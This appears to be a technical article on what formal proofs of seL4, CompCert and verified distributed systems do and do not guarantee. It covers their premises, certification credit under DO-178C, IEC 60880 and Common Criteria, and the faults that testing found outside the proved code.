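Verifying a driver adds more assumptions. Gus O'Hanley of the company Galois told the 2026 seL4 summit how a team verified an existing Ethernet driver written in C. The team had to write a model of the device from Intel's datasheet and replace the kernel's system calls with stand-ins that had minimal specifications. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney pointed out at the same meeting that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. His group instead derives device specifications from the hardware design, which it can do because the chip it uses is open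 source.

The remaining hardware premise is that the processor works as its manual describes. Heat, radiation and overclocking can each make this false, and so can Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells. Chip makers and system builders have to test for these. The Foundation also lists the consistency of Isabelle's logic and the correctness of its proof checker as premises, but considers the others much more likely to cause problems.

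The security theorems also have preconditions that depend on the product. For example, integrity holds between two programs only if the designer has not given either one write access to the other's memory. For the main 32-bit Arm configuration, a verified program can set up the system to match a description of which programs may access what, but the designer still has to get that description right.

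### A confidentiality proof that leaves out time

The confidentiality theorem compares two runs of the system. In a simple example, the security policy forbids any flow of information from a domain called Secret to a domain called Public, and the two runs start in states that look the same to Public and differ only in Secret's data. Roughly, the theorem is that the runs continue to look the same to Public, so code in Public cannot determine which data Secret holds.

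The meaning of "look the same" depends on the model. It covers the contents of memory and of the kernel's own data structures, but not how long anything takes, because the processor model used in the proof omits timing by design.

This allows a well-known kind of attack. A program in Secret reads one of two tables, depending on one bit of an encryption key. The read pushes some of Public's data out of the cache they share. When Public runs again, it times its own reads, and a slow one reveals which table Secret used and therefore the value of the bit. In the model, Public's view is the same for either value of the bit, so the theorem is true even though the bit has leaked.

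Most of the other premises could be false in a particular system, but the Foundation says outright that the premise that the model captures every channel is false. The proof remains valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, which include storage inside the kernel but not time. In August 2026, Proofcraft announced the result for 64-bit Arm as a proof that the kernel stops an application from learning information without authorisation, and linked to the list of premises. A safety case should state the limits in the claim itself, for example: "On this single-core 64-bit Arm configuration, a program in one domain cannot learn another domain's data through memory or kernel state, except where the policy allows it."

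A "domain" in that claim is a group of threads that takes turns with other groups on a set schedule. The theorem holds only between domains, so it doesn't cover every pair of threads. Until June 2026, developers had to compile a single schedule into the kernel for the system's whole lifetime. Proofcraft has since extended the kernel and its proof so that a system can switch between schedules, such as one for start-up and one for normal operation.

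The system's designer has to decide whether timing leaks matter. They are unlikely to matter in an infusion pump whose software holds no secrets, but they could defeat the purpose of a machine that keeps encryption keys next to downloaded programs. Rob Sison reported at the 2026 summit that researchers at UNSW Sydney were still working on a proof that seL4 can also block timing channels.

### The helicopter trials

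The US military research agency DARPA tested seL4 against attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016) reports that at the start of the programme, a red team (hackers working for the defenders) could have taken over the helicopter almost as easily as breaking into a home Wi-Fi network. Engineers then rebuilt its software in separate partitions. In the summer of 2015, the red team had six weeks to attack the new version, starting with access to one part of the onboard computer system. They could not reach the flight controls from there or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

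During a flight in 2017, malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick used in maintenance attacked the aircraft. Klein and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) that the attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the aircraft's safe operation. DARPA also invited hackers at DEF CON in 2021 to steal a drone running seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

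These trials tested things the proofs leave out, because an attacker could target the boot code, a driver or badly chosen access rights. For whatever the proofs do cover, six weeks without a break-in is weaker evidence than a proof. Besides changing the kernel, the engineers had divided the software into components and rewritten some of it, so the result supports an argument about the whole design, and the kernel's isolation is one step in that argument.

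### Assurance arguments generated from a design

Research that began under HACMS also produced a tool that generates such arguments automatically, described in *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014). Engineers write a model of the system's architecture, listing its components and their connections, and rules for what would justify a claim. For example, a rule might allow the claim "the camera cannot command the flight controller" if every path between the two passes through a filter and the kernel enforces the separation. The tool applies the rules to the model and builds a tree of claims and evidence, much like a GSN diagram. If someone later adds a direct connection from the camera to the flight controller, the tool reports that the claim is no longer supported.

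Under a later DARPA programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, the aerospace company Collins added Resolute to a larger set of tools that could also generate code for seL4 from the same model. The current successor to that toolset is INSPECTA, a Collins project within DARPA's PROVERS programme. At the 2026 summit, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University described how INSPECTA's tools attach a formal contract to each component, generate monitors that check the contracts while the system runs, and feed into an assurance-case framework. AI agents now draft models, contracts and code for INSPECTA, and people validate the properties and audit the work at set points.

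Generating a safety case from rules solves a practical problem, because one written by hand easily falls out of date when the design changes. The generated argument still depends on its premises. If the rules don't require a check for whether the camera has direct memory access (DMA), the tool will build a complete argument for a system in which the camera can overwrite the kernel. An assessor should therefore read the rules first, since a condition missing from a rule affects every argument that uses it.

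### Stronger than the standard requires, but not certified

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs & Certification* compares the proofs with the requirements of several standards. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven evaluation assurance levels. The highest, EAL7, requires formal models of the security policy, the functional specification and the design, with formal links between them. It allows an informal mapping from the design to the code. The seL4 proofs extend to the code and, in some configurations, to the binary.

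But these requirements belong to only one of the standard's six assurance classes, development. The others include testing, vulnerability assessment and support over the product's life. The Foundation therefore says that using seL4 "does not automatically solve all security objectives", though it gives "a large boost" on development.

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, grades risks from ASIL A to ASIL D, where D covers risks such as a likely fatal injury that the driver can hardly prevent. For the two highest grades, it recommends formal verification of software units, but only the specification has to be formal, so testing against a formal specification also counts. A carmaker that uses seL4 goes well beyond this recommendation but must still meet the rest of the standard. The seL4 Foundation makes a similar comparison with DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software.

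Stronger evidence can create extra work if a standard doesn't allow for it. June Andronick, who heads both Proofcraft and the Foundation, found that a draft European cybersecurity standard for operating systems didn't mention formal verification. The maker of a proved kernel would still have had to run a source-code analyser to look for memory errors that the proof had already ruled out. She proposed three additions to allow for proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The drafters had accepted all three by the 2026 summit, but the standard was not yet final.

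No seL4-based product appears to hold a published certificate under Common Criteria, ISO 26262 or DO-178C, and the Foundation's comparison lists none. The Chinese carmaker NIO began mass production of a car with an seL4-based operating system in September 2024, but *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024) still listed "Safety certification for core services" as a future consideration. The company Kry10 has written a safety manual for its seL4-based system, and in September 2026 presented the manual as "a step toward" certified systems. seL4 also runs in national security systems, and governments may have approved some of these without announcing it.

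The seL4 Foundation has given "interim endorsement" to TRENTOS, an operating system based on seL4 (*Interim endorsement for TRENTOS OS and training*). The Foundation promotes the kernel, and its endorsement is not an evaluation under a standard. By contrast, L4Re, a different microkernel from the L4 family, has a Common Criteria certificate from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) at EAL4 with some additional requirements. Common Criteria doesn't require formal methods below EAL6. A developer can cite the seL4 proofs as evidence for a claim about isolation, but calling seL4 "certified to EAL7" would be false.

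## The CompCert compiler and credit from certifiers

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program prescribes. Xavier Leroy of the French research institute Inria and his colleagues developed it, and the German company AbsInt has sold it since 2015. Users have obtained certification credit for the proof, meaning a certifier's agreement that a piece of evidence meets an objective, which lets the applicant drop or reduce other work.

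Correct compilation matters to a safety case because much of the evidence concerns source code. If the compiler silently turns a correct program into wrong machine code, an error known as miscompilation, that evidence no longer applies to the running system. Leroy (2009), in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, gives this as the reason for verifying a compiler, so that safety properties engineers prove about the source code also hold for the executable.

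### What the theorem promises

Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *CompCert*, call the theorem semantic preservation. In slightly different words, it reads:

*Suppose the compiler turns a source program S into a compiled program C without reporting an error. Then every observable behaviour of C either equals an allowed behaviour of S or improves on one, by replacing undefined behaviour with more defined behaviour.*

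A behaviour consists of the program's outcome (it finishes normally, stops with a run-time error, or runs forever) and a record of its inputs and outputs. The record includes system calls and accesses to "volatile" memory, through which a program may control a device. For an engine controller, the theorem covers which commands the software sends to the fuel system and in what order, but not how long the software takes or how much memory it needs.

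The compiled program C may have fewer behaviours than the source program S because the C language standard leaves some choices to the compiler. In the expression f() + g(), for example, either function may run first. If each function prints its own name, the source program has two allowed behaviours, and the compiled program has to exhibit only one of them.

Undefined behaviour is the standard's term for errors after which anything may happen. Kästner and colleagues illustrate it with this program:

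```
int main(void)
{ int t[2];
  t[2] = 1;    // only t[0] and t[1] exist
  return 0;
}
```

The assembly code doesn't check bounds, so it writes 1 to whatever lies after the array on the stack. If that location is unused padding, the program ends normally. If it holds main's return address, the processor jumps to address 1, with unpredictable effects. CompCert may also delete the assignment because nothing reads the array afterwards, in which case the program also ends normally. The theorem permits all three outcomes, so a test run that ends normally is no evidence about a build with other compiler options.

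Anyone who relies on the theorem must therefore establish that compilation succeeded, which is easy to see, and that the source program is free of undefined behaviour, which takes separate evidence. Every behaviour of C is then an allowed behaviour of S. For example, if no allowed behaviour of S opens two particular valves at once, no behaviour of C does either. As with seL4, this reasoning does not extend to confidentiality.

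CompCert compiles C in 20 passes through 11 intermediate languages. For each pass between the parsed C program and the assembly code, the developers proved a step-by-step correspondence like the one between seL4's C code and its specification, then joined the correspondences. The proof took six person-years and 100,000 lines in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. Some difficult algorithms needed no proof, including register allocation, which decides which variables to keep in the processor's few fast registers. Since version 2.0, which CompCert's release notes date to 2013, an unproved program has computed the allocation and the compiler has checked it, much as a user checks the witness from a certifying algorithm.

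### Emergency generators at nuclear plants

MTU Friedrichshafen makes diesel engines that drive emergency generators of up to 7 megawatts in nuclear power plants. If the grid fails, these generators power the systems that control and cool the reactor core. An electronic control unit keeps the engine stopped or running at a given speed, as the plant operator requires. The unit's software complies with IEC 60880, the international standard for software that performs the most safety-critical functions in nuclear plants.

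MTU had been using a conventional compiler with a long record of reliable use. New bugs still turned up occasionally, and MTU had to evaluate each one and sometimes change its code and review checklists. Once the supplier stopped supporting that version, MTU had two expensive options. It could pay the supplier to check whether newly found bugs also affected the old version, or it could qualify a newer version with a commercial test suite.

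Tool qualification means showing a certifier that a development or verification tool is reliable. MTU asks for three kinds of evidence: a structured development process, good experience among users, and validation of the tool's results. For validation, Kästner and colleagues divided the route from source code to executable into stages and chose evidence for each.

| Stage | Tool that does the work | Main evidence |
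|---|---|---|
| Writing the source | Engineers and a code generator | The Astrée analyser shows that the code has no undefined behaviour |
| Preprocessing | GCC | A test suite |
| Compilation | CompCert | The proof, plus a public test suite for the unproved parts |
| Assembling and linking | GCC | Valex compares the executable with CompCert's output |

Preprocessing expands abbreviations called macros and inserts shared header files. No proof covers it, so MTU allowed only very basic macros and tailored the test suite to them. The tests are good evidence only if the source stays within these limits, which a rule checker built into Astrée confirms. The checker covers more than 85 per cent of MTU's coding guidelines. A person must check the rest, such as whether names are understandable.

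CompCert writes assembly code, which an assembler and a linker turn into the final executable. Valex, a tool supplied with CompCert, disassembles this executable and compares it with CompCert's internal version of the assembly code. It looks for every function that CompCert compiled and kept, and checks that the instructions match. It also checks the size, initial data and placement of variables. If the linker put a variable in the wrong section of memory, Valex should report the error for that executable, whatever its cause.

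Astrée addresses the theorem's second condition. It computes a superset of the program's possible behaviors, so it may raise false alarms, but if it raises no alarms, the program has no run-time errors of the kinds it covers. In the program above, it would report the write to t[2]. No proof in the chain covers Valex or Astrée, so MTU qualified both under the same strategy as the compiler.

The argument still depends on Astrée and CompCert using the same semantics for C. The seL4 developers chose to check GCC's output instead of using CompCert because, as Gernot Heiser explained, they could not be sure that CompCert's assumptions about C matched those of their own proofs, which use a different logic. At MTU, strict coding rules reduce the risk of a mismatch by mostly limiting the code to integer arithmetic with few type conversions and forbidding several constructs that compilers handle differently.

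Moving to CompCert required only one change to the C source, plus some new assembly code. The old compiler accepted a special marker on functions that respond to interrupts and added instructions to save the processor's registers. CompCert doesn't accept that marker, so MTU wrote those instructions by hand, and the theorem doesn't cover them. MTU still ran its functional tests, first on a simulator and then on a real engine. The software passed them all, with no sign of a compiler error.

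### Why the proof allowed optimisation

MTU had switched optimisation off in its old compiler, which kept the machine code easy to trace back to the source and avoided any errors the optimiser might introduce. Developers of the most critical aircraft software have often done the same. Leroy (2014) points out in *How much is a mechanized proof worth, certification-wise?* that traditional testing cannot validate optimisations because they depend on context. A compiler might translate a multiplication correctly in thousands of test programs and go wrong only where the surrounding code leads it to reuse an earlier result. CompCert's proof covers every context, so MTU turned optimisation on.

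The worst-case response time for one computing cycle fell by 28 per cent, and the worst-case running time of the main control function alone fell by 41 per cent. Total stack use, the memory for local variables and function calls, fell by about 40 per cent. Most of the speedup came from keeping values in registers instead of fetching them from memory. Static analysis tools calculated upper bounds on time and stack use from the executables. A safety argument needs upper bounds because the slowest run may never occur in a test.

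The comparison is between optimised code from CompCert and unoptimised code from the old compiler, so it measures what MTU gained from being allowed to optimise. It is not evidence that CompCert optimises better than its competitors.

### Proofs under the aviation standards

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, sets objectives and lets the applicant choose the methods. Developers derive high-level software requirements from the system's requirements. They then derive an architecture and low-level requirements from the high-level ones. A low-level requirement may specify the outputs of a single function. Finally, they write the source code and build the executable. They must verify each step, and more critical software must meet more objectives, from level D up to level A.

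Two companion documents to DO-178C are relevant to CompCert. DO-333 explains how formal methods can meet the objectives, and DO-330 covers tool qualification. EASA and the FAA, the European and American aviation authorities, accept DO-178C as a means of compliance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* and *AC 20-115D*, respectively. Under both, applicants should also satisfy the objectives in the companion documents where those apply.

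Unit testing shows what a proof might replace. Leroy gives the example of a C function that returns the larger of two numbers:

```
double max(double x, double y)
{ if (x >= y) return x; else return y; }
```

He lists 15 tests for it, including max(0, 1) = 1 and some with infinite values. A proof could cover all inputs, but first someone has to write the requirement formally, and "returns the larger number" isn't enough. Floating-point arithmetic includes a value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as 0 divided by 0. Any comparison x >= y involving NaN is false, so max(NaN, 0) returns 0 and max(0, NaN) returns NaN. The requirement has to specify whether this is acceptable.

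*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues who worked on DO-333, explains its approach to such proofs. A formal analysis must be sound, meaning it never declares a property true when it may be false. Someone must also review whether each formal requirement faithfully represents the informal one. A proof about C does not by itself cover the executable, so the applicant needs evidence of "property preservation", meaning that what was true of the source is still true of the object code.

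Proofs also upset the usual way of judging whether verification has gone far enough. With tests, engineers measure which parts of the code have run. Code that no test reaches may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. A proof runs nothing, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four tasks:

- Verify each requirement completely, and justify every assumption behind the proof.
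- Show that the set of requirements is complete, with an output specified for every input condition.
- Show that no output depends on an input it should not depend on.
- Find code that serves no requirement, by review or by an analysis other than a formal one.

Before DO-333 existed, Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M (Moy and Ledinot, 2013, *Testing or Formal Verification*). Engineers wrote the low-level requirements of each C function as preconditions and postconditions, and a proof tool checked the code against them. Airbus then had to analyse the compiler's output separately to show that the proved properties still held after compilation. Even with this extra work, the proofs took less effort overall than unit tests, mainly because engineers could rerun them after a change.

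Qualifying the compiler would address property preservation more directly, but Moy and Ledinot report that companies rarely tried it because of the effort. França, Favre-Felix and colleagues compare the work of qualifying a development tool with that of developing the flight control software itself. Under DO-330, the effort depends on the damage the tool could do, with TQL-1 the most demanding level:

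| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its results justify reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, in other cases | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A compiler belongs in the first row because it can introduce an error into the aircraft's software, whereas a static analyser can only fail to find one.

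### From "not a certification" to the first credit

In a 2014 talk, Leroy called the qualification of a C compiler "very hypothetical". Nobody had attempted it, and he thought it might not be economically viable. He recounted that when researchers promised aircraft engineers stronger guarantees than testing could give, the engineers replied that their software had no known flaws. They were more interested in cheaper unit testing, quicker re-testing after a change, and better performance. They also wanted to see a certification plan, and "It's proved in Coq" did not count as one, so Leroy concluded that formal verification is not the same as certification.

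At first sight, the proof fits the standard well. The formal specifications of C and assembly language resemble high-level requirements, the compiler's functions in Coq resemble low-level requirements, and the proof resembles an automated verification activity. But Leroy found several things that didn't fit:

- DO-178C requires every piece of code to correspond to a requirement. CompCert's theorem concerns behaviour, so it cannot show that the compiler added no dead code, because instructions that never run don't affect behaviour.
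- Aviation practice prefers separate teams for development and verification. People who write verified software usually define a function and prove its properties straight away.
- Coq turns its definitions into a program in another language, OCaml, through a process called extraction. Leroy described extraction as "highly suspect" from a certifier's point of view, and expected that someone would have to review the resulting OCaml code by hand.
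- No standard technique validates a formal description of C. Leroy favoured making the description executable and testing it.

Twelve years later, AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) announced that CompCert had passed qualification for a computer on the ATR 42 and ATR 72 regional airliners. For the first time, an applicant could claim certification credit for using a compiler in critical avionics software, under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330 together. CompCert's March 2026 notice describes "a huge effort" by AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus.

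The credit supports the property-preservation objective, even when the compiler optimises. It can also reduce the testing of object code against low-level requirements, including tests of robustness to abnormal inputs. For max, an applicant could prove the C function correct for all inputs and then drop some of the tests otherwise required on the compiled code.

Most of the work under DO-178C remains when CompCert is used. CompCert only preserves properties of the C code when compiling it to assembly, so someone first has to prove those properties and rule out undefined behaviour. Reviewers still have to judge whether the requirements are right and complete. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and the main way of verifying the executable. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that using formal methods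 leaves the objectives for verifying the executable unchanged, but changes the objectives for judging whether that verification was adequate.

AbsInt's announcement omits the tool qualification level, the CompCert version and which tests the applicant dropped. An assessor of another product can cite the announcement as a precedent for this kind of credit, but not as a measure of how much testing a proof can replace. AbsInt offers a support kit to reduce the effort for later applicants.

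### Reactor protection at Framatome

The French nuclear company Framatome uses CompCert in TXS Core, its platform for building safety control systems in nuclear plants. Engineers draw a diagram that connects ready-made function blocks, and a code generator turns it into C. Since version 4.5 of the platform, CompCert has compiled that C code for an Arm processor. A proof about the compiler doesn't cover errors in the code generator, so Framatome also checks every generated program.

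*Certified Translation in TXS Core*, by Kreckel and Bérard, describes a check in which a separate program reads both the diagram and the C code generated from it. The program confirms that both contain the same blocks and connections, and that each block runs before any block that uses its result. For example, if a temperature block feeds an alarm block, the C code must call the temperature block first so that the alarm uses the current cycle's reading. Framatome wrote the checker independently of the generator and in a different programming language, so that one mistake would be unlikely to affect both.

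The generated C code may contain thousands of consecutive assignments that each copy a few bytes, and the system executes all of them in every cycle, typically every 50 milliseconds. CompCert's machine code for this pattern was about twice as large and slow as GCC's. Bérard added an optimisation to a research version of CompCert that merges neighbouring copies and then splits them into pieces the hardware can move in one step. On code and hardware from a reactor protection system, these sections became 1.9 times smaller and faster, about as good as GCC's. Bérard proved the optimisation correct, so it did not weaken CompCert's correctness theorem.

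Framatome's engineers simulate and analyse the diagrams, not the machine code. Kreckel and Bérard argue that a trustworthy translation justifies relying on those results. They also state that the final system still needs comprehensive validation, even if the translation is proved correct. For example, the diagram itself may contain a wrong alarm threshold.

### What users of CompCert still have to trust

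The MTU engineers filled the gaps that mattered for their product. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) tried to list every place where an error could make CompCert generate wrong code, and compared the list with the bugs people had found.

Coq itself has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé are not very worried, because a developer would have to trigger such a bug by accident, and it would have to let a faulty optimisation through unnoticed. That is reasonable for a team with no wish to deceive, but it would not reassure someone receiving a proof from an untrusted producer, because the producer could search for such a bug on purpose.

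Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no case in which extraction to OCaml had caused CompCert to miscompile a program. CompCert relies on a few logical axioms, but logicians have shown that these are consistent with Coq's logic. A different risk comes from the unproved OCaml functions that CompCert calls, such as the register allocator. Coq assumes that a function always gives the same answer for the same input, but an OCaml function can give different answers on different calls. Monniaux and Boulmé found no bug from this source either.

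The front end, which reads the text of a C program, contained errors. Most of it has no proof, although the parser and a type checker do. One program declared a global array t with three entries. Inside a function, it then declared a new array t with four entries and, on the same line, an array s of the same size as t. The C standard gives s four entries, but CompCert's front end gave it three, and the proved part of the compiler then correctly translated this wrong version of the program.

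Most of the bugs were after the last proved step. The proof ends with a data structure that represents assembly code, and unproved OCaml code prints it as text. For some instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third, the printer put the arguments in the wrong order. The error went unnoticed for some time because the output was still valid assembly, which the assembler accepted, and few programs used these instructions.

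Some items in the data structure stand for several machine instructions, such as "copy this block of memory". Unproved code expands them, choosing the instructions based on the block's size and the registers in use. On four types of processor, the code for memory copies incorrectly tested whether two registers were the same, so CompCert produced wrong machine code without warning. Bérard's optimisation for Framatome also removes this risk, because it replaces the general expansion with a one-to-one translation of each small copy and includes a proof that the copies are correct.

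A wrong specification can also go unnoticed until someone changes the compiler. Certain expanded instructions on 64-bit Arm and RISC-V processors overwrote the register that holds a function's return address, but the formal specification omitted this. CompCert's code happened not to keep anything important there at that point. Many compilers leave the return address in that register throughout any function that calls no others, to save time. If the developers had added this optimisation on those processors, such functions could have returned to the wrong place, and every proof would still have passed.

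Other assumptions concern the code around the compiled program. The theorem covers a program that starts in its own main function, but not calls from code that another compiler produced. If CompCert assumes that the upper half of a 64-bit register is zero when the lower half holds a 32-bit number, and the other compiler leaves old data there, the function CompCert compiled may calculate with the wrong number. CompCert also assumes that a request for memory always succeeds. In principle, an optimisation could use this assumption to delete a program's check for running out of memory, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

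None of the bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé found in CompCert was in its proved part, and random testing has found far fewer errors in CompCert than in ordinary compilers. They also found no bugs in the axioms or in extraction, which researchers have put much effort into removing from the trusted computing base. They recommend systematic tests of the code that expands and prints instructions and, above all, a way to check CompCert's description of assembly language against real processors.

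## Looking for faults that the proof does not cover

People have tried to break verified software by testing it as hard as any other software. Tests of a compiler, three distributed systems and a compression library all found faults, but almost none were in the proved code.

### Random programs against eleven compilers

Csmith is a tool that writes random C programs to test compilers. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its global variables. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. If two checksums differ, at least one of the compilers has made a mistake. With three or more compilers, the one that disagrees with the rest is probably wrong, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance.

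The comparison is fair only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning. The 1999 standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between permitted behaviours. Csmith generates programs that don't depend on any of them, partly by analysing each program as it writes it and partly by adding run-time checks, for example around additions that might overflow.

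In three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 were in GCC, whose developers considered 25 serious enough to block a release. Every compiler, including several routinely used for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert was one of the eleven. Version 1.6 mistranslated this function:

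```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should always return 1. CompCert's version returned 0 because it compared the two sides as unsigned numbers, and the bits for −1 are a very large number when read as unsigned. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which had no proof at that point. CompCert's main developer responded in part by extending the proof to conversions between integer types.

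Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction to move the stack pointer by 44,432 bytes, a number too large for the instruction's 16-bit field. The description set no limit on the size of the move, so the proof allowed it. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

By early 2011, Csmith could no longer make the development version of CompCert produce wrong code, although Yang and colleagues had spent about six CPU-years trying. They had found bugs in the optimisers of all the other compilers but none in CompCert's. However, Csmith did not yet generate floating-point arithmetic, recursion or dynamic memory, so the testing provides no evidence about how CompCert handles those.

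The study also gives a reason to be wary of test coverage. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own test suite increased the share of GCC's lines executed only from 75.13 to 75.58 per cent. Yet Csmith had found many bugs that the suite missed, mostly in code that the suite already ran.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps data on several servers that have to agree, even when machines crash and the network loses messages. Protocols such as Paxos and Raft specify how the servers reach agreement, and programmers often get them wrong. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, wrote test cases, and built a fuzzer that duplicates and reorders network packets, interrupts disk writes and makes the operating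 system return errors. They found 16 bugs:

| System | Specification | Unverified glue code | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Verdi | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Glue code connects the proved code to the network, the disk and the clients. The glue code, the specification and the auxiliary tools together typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted computing base.

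None of the bugs in the verified systems was in a protocol, although the team searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs in particular. They also read a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, including Cassandra and ZooKeeper, and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The absence of protocol bugs from the verified systems is still striking, although the totals are not comparable because the unverified products have many more features and users than the verified prototypes.

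Fonseca and colleagues explain that proof acts as a form of redundancy. A proved component can violate its proved property only if the code contains an error and the specification or the verifier contains another that happens to hide it. Glue code is not proved, so a single error in it is enough to cause a failure.

The faults described in these studies and in more recent reports were in the specification, the premises, the glue code, the proof checker, or a deployed object that differed from the proved one. Each needs a different kind of test.

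### Specifications that are too weak

When a client of IronFleet gets no reply, it sends its request again. The server must recognise the duplicate, or a request to add 1 to a counter may add 2. IronFleet's server checked for duplicates, but the specification didn't require it to. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server to disable the check, it still passed verification.

IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission. They had proved a property called linearizability, which they understood not to include protection against duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues thought that most application developers would expect that protection. An assessor who saw only the word "linearizable" in a safety case could not have known whether the proof covered duplicates.

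Developers can test for a weak specification by breaking the program on purpose and checking whether it still verifies. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this by disabling randomly chosen conditions, updates and statements in functions the developer selects. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to produce a version that had lost the duplicate check and still verified.

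Chapar's specification bug was an assertion that could not fail. An example program was supposed to check that anyone who sees a post announcing a photo can also see the photo. The assertion should have tested the photo, but it tested whether the post was empty, inside a branch that runs only if the post reads "Uploaded".

### Premises that fail in deployment

Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. If a client sets a value to "NA" and then to "Request", and the network later delivers a second copy of the first update, the server applies it again and restores the old value. Fonseca and colleagues classify this as a glue-code bug and found that their fuzzer could expose it by duplicating packets.

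The only failure inside code extracted from a proof came from a premise about resources. A Verdi function that lists missing log entries calls itself once for each entry. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function used up the stack and crashed the leading server. The proof did not cover stack memory. Fonseca and colleagues did not find this fault with their toolkit, and they suggest monitoring the verified code's memory use under load.

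Other premises restrict how people may use the software. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, call these restrictions side effects of the proof. Their main example is seL4's confidentiality theorem, which at that time applied only if the kernel's mechanism for delivering device interrupts was off, because the kernel doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Without interrupts, a driver has to keep checking its device for events, which is impractical for many products. Memory isolation probably still holds with interrupts on, but nobody had proved a version of the theorem for that case.

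Murray and van Oorschot think it naive to expect every premise of a large proof to hold in a practical system, and they see little incentive for anyone outside certification labs to check. They don't document a case of users breaking a restriction, but their expectation is reasonable because following a restriction is inconvenient and ignoring it produces no error message. An assessor can ask for each restriction to be a separate requirement on the installed system, with a check that runs again after every update. For seL4's interrupts, the check could be a script that reads the configuration.

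A premise can also fail because the model of the hardware leaves something out. When Murray and his colleagues finished the confidentiality proof in 2012, they warned that a careless port of seL4 to a new processor might leave an extra register uncleared when switching between partitions. Programs could then pass messages through that register, and the proof might still hold because the kernel never read it. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the ARMv6 processor for which they had verified the kernel. The kernel failed to clear processor state that records exclusive access to memory. To search for other channels, researchers proved similar properties over a more detailed model of Arm's instructions, which the model's developers had tested against real processors.

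### Unverified glue code

Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events so that a server could recover from a crash. Its glue code emptied the old snapshot file before it had safely written the new one, and a crash between the two steps lost the data. Another fault let a client insert extra commands. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but didn't check for these characters in the client's data, so a key with a line break in the right place turned one command into two, and the proved code executed both correctly.

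The proof depends on specific behavior from the glue code, which can be tested without the proved code. Fonseca and colleagues wrote small programs that used only Verdi's glue and checked that messages arrived intact and that the log survived a restart. Together with the fuzzer, these tests detected 10 of the 11 glue-code bugs. The team built the tests after finding the bugs, so this figure is not an estimate of how many unknown bugs the tests would catch.

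The attack on the verified zlib library in 2026 showed the same pattern. The experimenter first removed all theorems and documentation so that the attacking AI agent would not decide the search was pointless. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, 16 fuzzers then ran for about 19 hours against six parts of the library. The ZIP code, which had not been proved correct, crashed because it requested as much memory as the file's header specified, without first comparing the header with the actual file as the ordinary unzip program does. An assessor can look for such gaps by listing every function that reads external data and checking which theorem covers it.

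### Faults in the proof checker

IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, ran a verifier on each source file and searched its output for the line that counts errors. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier still printed that line with an error count of zero, then reported the crash on the next line, which NuBuild didn't read. The copy of the prover in IronFleet's distribution always crashed because it came with incompatible libraries, so NuBuild accepted every program, even one that asserted a falsehood.

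Users can expose this kind of fault by testing whether the checker rejects a false statement before they rely on its acceptance. Fonseca and colleagues recommend running this test on the machine that performs the real check, at the latest when building the release version.

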